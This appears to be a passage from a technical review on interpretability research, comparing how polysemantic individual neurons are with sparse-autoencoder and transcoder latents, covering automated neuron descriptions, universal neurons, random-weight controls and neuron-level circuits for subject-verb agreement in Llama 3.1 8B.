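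Other features use one neuron or a few. Gurnee and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track position within a line of text. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight such latents closely followed a single neuron. The same model had no dedicated neuron for the colour red in the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. Instead, three polysemantic neurons were active together, and the latents that clearly represented "red" combined two to four neurons.

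Some latents may look spread over many neurons mainly because training barely moved them from their random starting directions. In one type of transcoder, latents that matched no neuron had often stayed close to those directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In another type, most of the latents that were still active had moved away from them. A random starting direction is unlikely to explain the Arabic latent's spread, since a dictionary trained on a second model contained a very similar latent.

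## How many features does one neuron respond to?

Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It seems to respond to four features, but four is only the number of kinds of text that people noticed and named. A different sample of text, or a different way of choosing examples from it, could give a different number.

### Why unrelated inputs share neurons

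Korean text and HTTP requests rarely appear in the same passage, so one neuron can respond to both with little ambiguity. Suppose a layer has five neurons and each property of the text activates two of them. Five neurons form ten pairs, so the layer can represent ten properties, and each neuron helps represent four. Neuron 1 could respond to citations together with neuron 2, to dialogue with neuron 3, to HTTP requests with neuron 4, and to Korean with neuron 5. As long as a text has only one of the ten properties, the active pair identifies which one.

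If a text contains both Korean and an HTTP request, neurons 1, 4 and 5 are all active. If neurons 4 and 5 together represent DNA, a later neuron that detects this pair will be active even though the text contains no DNA. As in the toy models, this interference does more harm when the two features often occur together, so French text and the names of French towns would be a much worse pair to combine.

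This would explain why the inputs that activate a polysemantic neuron often seem to have nothing in common.

### Strong and weak activations

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often sort a large collection of texts by the neuron's activation and read the top 10 or 20. Suppose that, in a million tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 Korean tokens and an activation of 3 on 1,000 tokens each of citations, dialogue and HTTP requests. How much of the neuron's activity is Korean depends on what we count:

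| What we count | Korean share |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest activations | 100% |
| Squared activation | 27% |
| Total activation | 10% |
| Tokens on which the neuron is active | 3% |

Someone who reads only the top 20 examples will call this a Korean neuron. A fairer method is to divide the activation range, from zero to the maximum, into bands and read examples from each. Here, examples from the band around 3 would include the other three kinds of text, though they wouldn't show how common each kind is. The toy models also produced neurons like this, with one primary feature and several weaker ones.

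Weak activations may not deserve to count as much as strong ones. The down-projection multiplies every activation by the same weights, so an activation of 3 has 30% of the effect of an activation of 10. If effects of that size don't change what later layers compute, the neuron has one meaning in practice. Otherwise, the three kinds of text that activate it more weakly account for most of what the neuron contributes.

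### The BERT illusion

The strongest activations can also mislead if all the texts come from one source. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studies BERT, a Google language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The paper calls these numbers neurons, but they are coordinates of the model's final hidden state, not neurons of an MLP block.

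The Quora questions with the highest values on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets could have confidently described what the coordinate responds to, but the three descriptions would have been unrelated.

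To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of sentences with the highest values on some coordinate, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across the datasets, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Random directions showed patterns just as often, in 27 of 33 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how the vectors are arranged. The four datasets occupy separate regions of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and resemble one another, whether or not the direction is meaningful.

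Some meanings did hold across datasets. For 1.9% of pairings between a coordinate and a common token, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily along the coordinate in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. This happened most often for the quotation mark and words such as "can", "is" and "are", which are less striking than the song titles and historical events that annotators noticed.

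These results don't show that MLP neurons are as arbitrary as random directions, because the activation function gives MLP neurons a privileged basis, which BERT's final hidden state lacks. But a clear pattern among the top ten examples is weak evidence about what a neuron or a random direction represents.

### Explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a whole model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They recorded each neuron's activations on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest activations, with the activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 described a neuron as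 active on citations.

GPT-4 then received only the description and some excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Bills and colleagues call this simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description with a perfect simulator would score 1.

Most descriptions scored badly. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, and scores fell in deeper layers. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, but that most of these are not very interesting. A later audit found about 1,700 neurons scoring that high, or 0.6%.

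A low score can have several causes. If a neuron is equally active on n rare kinds of text that never occur together, and the description covers one of them perfectly, the correlation on randomly chosen text follows the same 1/√n rule as for split latents. It would be about 0.71 for two kinds and 0.5 for four. An average of 0.15 would correspond to more than 40 kinds, but it would be reckless to infer that many, because the simulator also makes mistakes and the neuron may respond to a single property that is hard to describe briefly or has no name. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but theirs scored low too, so GPT-4's weak descriptions explain only part of the low scores.

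A high score also doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, all with scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each description, and the researchers searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its description, and 50% of the words that activated it fit the description. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and one about the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about Thursday.

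Among these 300 neurons, the score had almost no correlation with how well the description did in the audit (−0.1). Huang and colleagues explain that a bad description can score well because the score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is only about 0.5%, so the error almost never affects the score. The research group EleutherAI makes the same criticism of simulation scoring and notes that the problem becomes more serious as the units being described become more specific.

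The audit is strict because it counts any activation above zero, including some that may be too weak to matter. Even so, it is hard to call a neuron clean if half the words that activate it don't fit the best available description.

The method favours each neuron's strongest meaning. GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, and half the excerpts used for scoring also contained strong activations. Giving GPT-4 weaker examples lowered the scores, possibly because they revealed other meanings that a short description couldn't cover.

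*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) can give a neuron more than one description. The system breaks a neuron's activations down into small semantic components, groups these into separate meanings, and revises the description of each meaning by checking it against the neuron's activations. These descriptions correlate significantly better with the activations than those written in a single pass. Some improvement was to be expected, since the task is easier when several descriptions are allowed, but the result suggests that the low scores of 2023 were partly due to forcing one description on neurons with several meanings.

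### Neurons that recur in other models

If a neuron represents something the model needs, a second model trained from a different random start might develop a similar neuron. A neuron that combines unrelated features by accident is unlikely to appear twice. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find neurons worth interpreting without having to describe them first.

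They took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron i in one model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. The best match among tens of thousands of neurons will have a fairly high correlation by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess correlation of i = average over models of (best match among neurons − best match among randomly mixed neurons)

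Each mixed neuron is a random combination of the neurons in a layer. If the neuron axes were no better than other directions, the two terms would be about equal. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, but they admitted that no threshold is principled.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) counted as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but three models are too few to establish this. Pythia-160M also has a much smaller share than the small GPT-2, though the two are about the same size.

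Universal neurons differ from other neurons in the distribution of their inputs, which can be measured without reading the texts that activate them. Before the activation function, these inputs are usually negative and occasionally very large, as one would expect if each neuron detects one rare property. The inputs of other neurons are roughly Gaussian, as sums of many small, unrelated contributions tend to be.

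Most universal neurons had clear interpretations and fell into a few families:

| Family | Active on |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or word fragment, mostly in the first two layers |
| Previous token | Whatever follows a particular token, such as a comma |
| Position | Particular positions in the text, regardless of the words |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as places in Canada, medical text or non-English text |

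The unigram family includes neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Each is most active on its letter alone and less active on tokens that begin with that letter. So the inputs that activate a neuron weakly are sometimes related to those that activate it strongly.

Neurons in the later layers are often easier to describe by their effect on the output. Some raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower it. Those that lower it are more active when the next token does belong to the set, perhaps because they correct overconfident predictions. One neuron in the last layer hardly changes how the model ranks tokens but makes its predictions less certain overall. The texts that activate such a neuron would probably look unrelated, although its function is fairly simple.

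Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. The medium GPT-2 has 105 that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. Few duplicates have nearly identical weights, however. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. If that's right, some universal neurons are polysemantic too, since a shared common feature could be enough for a high correlation.

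The researchers regard the 1–5% figure as further evidence that neurons aren't the right unit of analysis for most behaviours. But the figure isn't the share of neurons with one clear meaning, because such a neuron won't count as universal if the other models spread its feature over several neurons or divide it differently.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly increased the loss, so the models use them.

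Some neurons are also clear but can't be found by looking for a striking word in their top examples. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and mostly independently of content. Their combined output is approximately a weighted sum over the surrounding words. Gibson could therefore use the weights and a single sample text to predict which neurons depend on the surrounding text, and found hundreds in a layer of 3,072. The method shows that these neurons respond to context, but not that each responds to only one kind of context.

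### Positive and negative activations

GPT-2's neurons use an activation function called GELU, which never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron can only be strongly active in one direction. Most newer models have gated MLP blocks. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the value of a neuron is

x = SiLU(g) · u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of the residual stream, and SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to g for strongly positive ones. If g = 3, then u = 2 gives an activation of about 5.7 and u = −2 gives −5.7. If g = −3, the same two values of u give only −0.28 and 0.28. The gate g mostly decides whether the neuron is strongly active, and the sign of u decides in which direction.

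A neuron like this can easily have two meanings. Suppose g is positive for numbers, while u is positive for years and negative for prices. Someone who sorts texts from the highest activation down will see only years, while someone who sorts by absolute value will see both years and prices and call the neuron polysemantic. The description "numbers" correctly predicts when the neuron is active, but it predicts the same activation for years and prices, so if the two are equally common, its predictions would have zero correlation with the actual activations. If we describe the positive and negative activations separately, each half has one clear meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski split neurons this way when matching them to transcoder latents.

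The two halves are still less independent than two latents would be. The down-projection multiplies the activation by a fixed vector, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds. If the neuron's response to years pushes the residual stream in one direction, its response to prices pushes it in the opposite direction. That suits features with opposite effects but is an awkward constraint on unrelated ones. Splitting by sign also only partly helps with a neuron that responds to ten kinds of text, since at least one half must still respond to five or more.

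### Clean neurons in current models

No one seems to have counted the clean neurons in any current model with a test comparable to those in the GPT-2 studies. The high accuracy of single-neuron probes can't replace such a count, because choosing the best neuron for each of 113 tasks selects at most 113 of the about 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes show that many properties can be predicted accurately from a single neuron, but they don't show what the typical neuron does.

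Transcoders give a rough idea of how many features a neuron responds to. In the layer of Gemma 3 27B that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, 37.1% of about 262,000 latents, or about 97,000, matched a neuron. The layer's 21,504 neurons have only 43,008 positive and negative halves, so the halves with a match have more than two matching latents each on average. The transcoder may be dividing single meanings into finer ones, or the halves may have several meanings. Either would explain why matching latents in Gemma 3 4B were active less often than their neurons.

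*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B depends on only about 200 neurons. But a neuron that is important for choosing between "is" and "are" could also respond to HTTP requests, and a test that contains only sentences for testing agreement would not reveal this.

The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall*, which profiled 239,616 neurons across 26 layers, makes a more optimistic claim that has the same problem. It argues that neurons that look polysemantic on a single prompt may become interpretable when we compare their activations across prompts that differ only slightly. This comparison is a good way to find out which difference a neuron responds to, but it keeps almost everything else in the text constant, so it misses any unrelated inputs that activate the neuron.

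Training can make single units much cleaner. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) replaces the usual neurons with products of two signals, each between 0 and 1, so that a unit can be read as "A and B" or "A and not B". Penalties during training push each signal towards 0 or 1 while keeping it from becoming constant. The resulting model is about as good as a conventional one, and 78% of the signals in its MLP blocks are crisp and depend on context. But only about half can be matched to a category of words by what they write to the residual stream, and abstract concepts are still spread over many units. Oskin also acknowledges that superposition can make a crisp unit active on unrelated tokens, so a crisp signal isn't necessarily monosemantic.

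## Are dictionary features easier to interpret than neurons?

Most descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored badly, but this supports using a dictionary only if descriptions of latents score better. Several studies have rated latents and neurons in the same way, and latents usually get higher ratings. It is less clear what the ratings measure.

### A blinded rater

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any metric they had, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons from their one-layer model without knowing which was which. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn scored each interval by how well it fitted a single hypothesis about the whole unit. The rubric covered his confidence, how specific the hypothesis was, and whether it agreed with both the texts that activated the unit and the output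 tokens it made more likely.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median latent interval scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The difference is large, but all the ratings come from one author of the paper, who may know both kinds of unit well enough to tell them apart without labels. The rubric is also based on one hypothesis per unit, so a neuron with four clear meanings could score as badly as one with none.

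The comparison left out 460 of the 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and the other 292 were active less than once in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Excluding them can't explain the result, because even if all 460 were counted as failures, the median latent would still be at about the 44th percentile of those included.

The researchers then had Claude describe each unit and simulate its activations, as GPT-4 had done for GPT-2 XL's neurons. The simulations were significantly more accurate for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which output tokens a unit makes more likely. Half the tokens were among those the unit boosts most and half were random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Claude's average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons. If Claude identified some tokens from the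 descriptions and guessed the rest, it identified about 48% for latents and 16% for neurons.

The output test is harder to dismiss than the others because autoencoders learn only from activations. If a description based on the texts that activate a latent also predicts the latent's effect on the output, the autoencoder's training can't have optimized for that match.

### PCA, ICA and random directions

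Cunningham and colleagues also compared dictionary latents with random directions and with the directions found by PCA and ICA, mainly in the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their dictionaries had twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions. They computed simulation scores for 150 directions from each method, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 simulating the activations.

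Latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, although the scores weren't high in absolute terms. These are the first five latents in one layer's dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
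| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

Their average is about 0.31.

The latents' advantage shrank in later layers. In layer 4 they scored about as well as ICA's directions, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or that late latents are harder to describe from the texts that activate them because they mainly influence the output.

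ICA did best among the alternatives even though it had less data. It converges slowly, so the researchers ran it on only about 4 million activation vectors, while PCA had as many as the autoencoders. They attribute ICA's success to its search for directions with non-Gaussian activations. Across latents, the score correlated weakly with kurtosis (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in its table).

ICA finds at most one direction per dimension, so where it does as well as a dictionary, the ratings give no reason to use more directions than dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. They argue for a larger dictionary because it reconstructs the activations more accurately, so its latents explain more of them. Even so, replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with a dictionary's reconstruction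 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

The "default basis" in the residual-stream comparison consists of the stream's coordinates, which aren't neurons in the strict sense. These coordinates scored no better than random directions. In the MLP layers, where the coordinates are neurons, the researchers found many latents that were more interpretable than neurons. But the dictionaries in that comparison had only as many latents as there are neurons. When the researchers trained dictionaries twice that size, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to be scored.

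These results support the claim that some directions are easier to interpret than the neuron axes, but they provide little evidence about whether there are more interpretable directions than neurons.

### Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma and Llama

Templeton and colleagues repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet. They first looked through 50 random latents and 50 random neurons, and found the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts and seemed significantly less interpretable. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. Its predictions were significantly better for latents on average.

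Claude 3 Opus also rated how well a unit's description matched the texts that activate it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the activating text). Latents again scored significantly higher than neurons from the preceding layer. The paper charts both results without stating the averages, so it's hard to say how large the gaps are.

The 0–3 rating measures specificity (whether the described property is present when the unit is active) but not sensitivity (whether the unit is active whenever the property is present). A latent that responds to only one in ten mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge could still get the top rating. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure, since it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the property. As a basic check, they confirmed that their Golden Gate Bridge latent was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's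 Wikipedia article in several languages.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares latents and neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It uses two yes-or-no tests in place of predicting exact activations, which takes more compute. In detection, a language model uses a description of the unit to identify which excerpts activate it. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the unit. Each unit was tested on 100 excerpts that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't.

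The median score for a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on Gemma was about 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, and larger dictionaries scored higher than smaller ones.

A latent's score depends on the test used. One latent, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 when a model had to predict its activations, because the description didn't specify which parts of the address activate it. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions (rank correlation 0.69).

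Some latents also look less specific to one concept when we consider their whole activation range. Paulo and colleagues describe one whose strongest examples concern buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 in detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74. The latent may just respond to a string of letters, as the neuron for river banks and savings banks may respond to the word "bank".

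Better descriptions might close some of the gap. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, describes every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the Transluce team generated several descriptions of each neuron from different sets of strongly activating examples, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the descriptions that scored best. That model's descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated metrics.

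That rules out a weak describer as the explanation for low neuron scores. Most neurons may still be hard to describe, since human descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons also scored low. A fair comparison would use equally good describers for latents and neurons.

Latents can have bad descriptions too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the most informative latent for each of many classification tasks and found that some of GPT-4o's descriptions were wrong. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues against using written descriptions at all, because a latent is interpretable if people can intuitively tell which texts activate it, even if they can't describe the pattern in a few words. It proposes two ways to measure this. The same argument applies to neurons, so low description scores may understate how interpretable they are as well.

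### Are rare units just easier to score?

Latents usually activate much less often than neurons, and this alone can raise their scores. A description can be too broad and still score well if the texts that would expose the error are rare, as in the example of the years 2000 and 2001.

A neuron that is active in half of all excerpts would not have this advantage, because the excerpts that don't activate it would often resemble those that do. A vague description would therefore cause many errors.

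Paulo and colleagues recognise this problem, since most of their latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text. They suggest using excerpts that activate similar latents instead, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions didn't distinguish a latent from similar ones.

A latent can also score lower because it rarely activates. A test that uses only a few random fragments may include none of a rare latent's strong activations, and the correlation is then a poor measure of how good the description is. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores on random fragments were much lower for every method, but latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in the early layers.

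They also considered a related source of unfairness. A latent's encoder has a bias, so it can ignore weak activations, whereas a PCA direction counts as active on every vector with a positive dot product, which may be about half of them. They report a separate check showing that this doesn't explain the latents' higher scores.

Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the k most active ones on each token. This raised the neurons' scores, but latents still scored significantly higher.

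Keeping the same number of neurons and latents active per token still doesn't make the individual units equally rare, because the dictionary has more latents than the layer has neurons. Suppose a layer has 14,336 neurons, a dictionary has 131,072 latents, and 50 of each are active on every token. The average neuron is then active on about 0.35% of tokens and the average latent on about 0.04%, roughly a ninth as often. To make them equally rare, we could cut the active neurons to five or six per token, but that would discard most of the layer's activity.

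It also isn't obvious that we should compare neurons and latents at matched activation frequencies. If a neuron responds to ten equally rare features that never occur together, it is active ten times as often as a latent for one of them. Raising the neuron's threshold until it is active as rarely as the latent may remove nine of its meanings. The test would then compare the latent with only the neuron's strongest meaning, and ignore the polysemanticity that the dictionary was supposed to remove.

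The rarity of latents probably explains part of the gap, though how much is unknown. It could also explain why Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for larger dictionaries, in which each latent tends to be active less often. Bricken and colleagues' output test is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses equal numbers of favoured and random tokens, however often the unit is active. But it still relies on descriptions, which are easier to write for units that are rarely active.

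### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

A dictionary might be easy to interpret simply because language is full of recognisable patterns, regardless of what the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys anything the model had learned.

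Many of the dictionary's latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts such as code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded from inspecting the latents that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

Heap and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before any training, and on two versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One of these versions kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different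 representation each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues rated 100 latents from each autoencoder by fuzzing. With random noise as input, the scores were near chance, as expected. The scores for random models were much closer to those for trained models, and in the largest Pythia model the two curves overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits the 2023 work, where they report that automated scores also distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

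It isn't clear that model size itself narrows the gap. Every autoencoder had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, so the larger models also had larger dictionaries. Larger dictionaries can have more specific latents, which are easier to score.

A transformer with random weights can produce interpretable latents because it still gives each token a fixed embedding. Every occurrence of "nature" starts from the same vector, and the random layers transform that vector without erasing the word's identity. An autoencoder can then learn a latent that "the word nature" describes perfectly.

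Suppose the input vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum of new directions with the same coefficients. Heap and colleagues also ran toy experiments in which random networks with a nonlinearity seemed to make their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

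The autoencoder's own training does seem to matter. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, a randomly initialised autoencoder scored only 0.55 in fuzzing, against about 0.76 for a trained one. The models and metrics differ from those behind the Pythia results, so the comparison is loose, but an untrained dictionary appears to give poor latents even though a trained one can give readable latents for an untrained language model.

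Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers, while those from random models stayed tied to one or a few, so they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing about trained models. They used entropy to measure how evenly each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if a latent responds to only one token. The fuzzing score doesn't capture this difference, since a latent for the word "nature" can score as well as one for errors in code.

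In a study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because its meaningful concepts are often already rare in the input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

A neuron in a random model responds to a random weighted sum of its inputs, so we would expect it to activate on an arbitrary set of tokens and be hard to describe. If that's right, the random-model result implies that latents would score higher than neurons even in a model that has learned nothing. Higher scores for latents in a trained model therefore can't by themselves show that the model computes with the latents.

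*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that latents which reappear in autoencoders trained from different random starts have higher interpretability scores on average. But a significant fraction of the latents found by only one autoencoder also score high, so another training run might miss a latent that is easy to describe.

A better comparison would exclude units that respond to a single token, match latents and neurons for rarity as far as possible, and subtract the scores obtained on a copy of the model with random weights. It would also include the output test. In the random model, the tokens a latent favours should be unrelated to the texts that activate it, so Claude's accuracy on this test should be close to 50%. The 74% for latents in the trained one-layer model is therefore better evidence of learned structure than a high fuzzing score,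 although the 58% for neurons suggests that they have some learned structure too.

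## Do circuits and interventions need a dictionary, or will neurons do?

A unit can be easy to describe and still play no part in the behaviour a researcher wants to explain, so researchers test which units matter by changing them and seeing how the output changes. For some years, most researchers who traced circuits at this level of detail used dictionary latents because they expected neuron circuits to be too large to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested this in a 2026 ICML paper and found neuron circuits about as small as latent circuits.

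### Scoring a circuit

Suppose a model is given the text "The parents", and the next token could be "are" or "is". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it computes probabilities. Let m be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues leave its units running and hold all other units of the same type at their average values (mean ablation). This gives m(C). They also measure m(M) for the intact model, m(∅) with every unit at its average, and m(C̄) with only the circuit's own units at their averages. Two scores follow:

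faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Each m is an average over test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the behaviour disappears without it. The name "completeness" is confusing, since lower is better.

For example, suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every unit at its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the model without it gives 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. When the units' effects add up, the two scores sum to 1, so one would be enough. Both are needed when units can substitute for each other. If neuron A and neuron B can each produce the full difference of 4, a circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because B still produces the full difference when A is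 set to its average.

In a circuit of MLP neurons, the attention blocks aren't counted as units and keep running throughout. The scores therefore measure only how much of the MLP blocks' contribution the circuit covers.

### Singular or plural

The test sentences come from Marks and colleagues (2025), who had built circuits out of SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. There are four patterns:

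| Sentence so far | Correct verb | Verb if the relevant noun changes number |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

For each pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 other pairs to score it. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural.

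The model was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison used latents from a public set of SAEs with eight latents per dimension, or 32,768 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. Separate SAEs covered the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream.

### Estimating which neurons matter

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron at each token position as a separate node, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million nodes. Removing each node in turn to measure its effect would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients and put the highest-scoring nodes in the circuit.

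Integrated Gradients (IG), the usual method, compares a node's value v(x) in the original sentence with its value v(x′) in the altered one:

score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average gradient of m between the two values

The average matters because the gradient at a single point can give the wrong score. Suppose a neuron goes from 0 to 2 and contributes ReLU(v − 1) to m, so m changes by 1. The gradient at v = 2 is 1, and multiplying it by the neuron's change of 2 gives a score of 2. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, which gives the correct score of 1. Arora and colleagues used ten steps for each average, and each step needs its own backward pass. The results can also be noisy in deep models.

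RelP, the alternative, needs one backward pass. For a given sentence, it replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that has the same output. It treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. The activation function SiLU(g) equals g times σ(g), where σ(g) is between 0 and 1, and RelP also treats σ(g) as a constant. Jafari and colleagues published the method in 2025. Arora and colleagues, who developed it at the same time, were the first to apply it to individual neurons.

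Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two inputs, g and u. With g = 3 and u = 2, the neuron's value is about 5.7, as in the earlier example. Multiplying each input by its gradient credits 5.7 to g and another 5.7 to u. Together these are twice the neuron's value, so RelP halves both. Without this step, the error would double with each MLP block, and the score of a path through ten blocks would be about a thousand times too high.

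Arora and colleagues used the linear approximation only to choose the neurons. They scored every circuit on the original model, so a bad approximation could have led them to worse circuits but couldn't have inflated the scores.

### About 200 neurons

With IG, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of MLP outputs as "neurons", although the outputs have no privileged basis. Much of the apparent advantage of latents over neurons came from that choice.

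With IG, circuits made from SAE latents were still somewhat smaller than those made from neurons, but with RelP the two were about the same size. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also slightly improved the circuits made from latents of the MLP outputs, but not those made from latents of the residual stream.

The comparison favored the SAEs in one way, because a circuit could include an SAE's error (the part of the vector it fails to reconstruct) as a single node. That node can carry up to 4,096 numbers but adds no more to the circuit's size than one latent does.

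The result doesn't depend on matched pairs of sentences. MLP activations also gave the smallest circuits when Arora and colleagues chose circuits from the original sentences alone, with zero as the comparison value, and when they ablated nodes by setting them to zero. They repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and on Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000. In the 2B model, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. MLP activations were competitive with the SAEs in both models, and the larger SAE was not much better than the smaller one.

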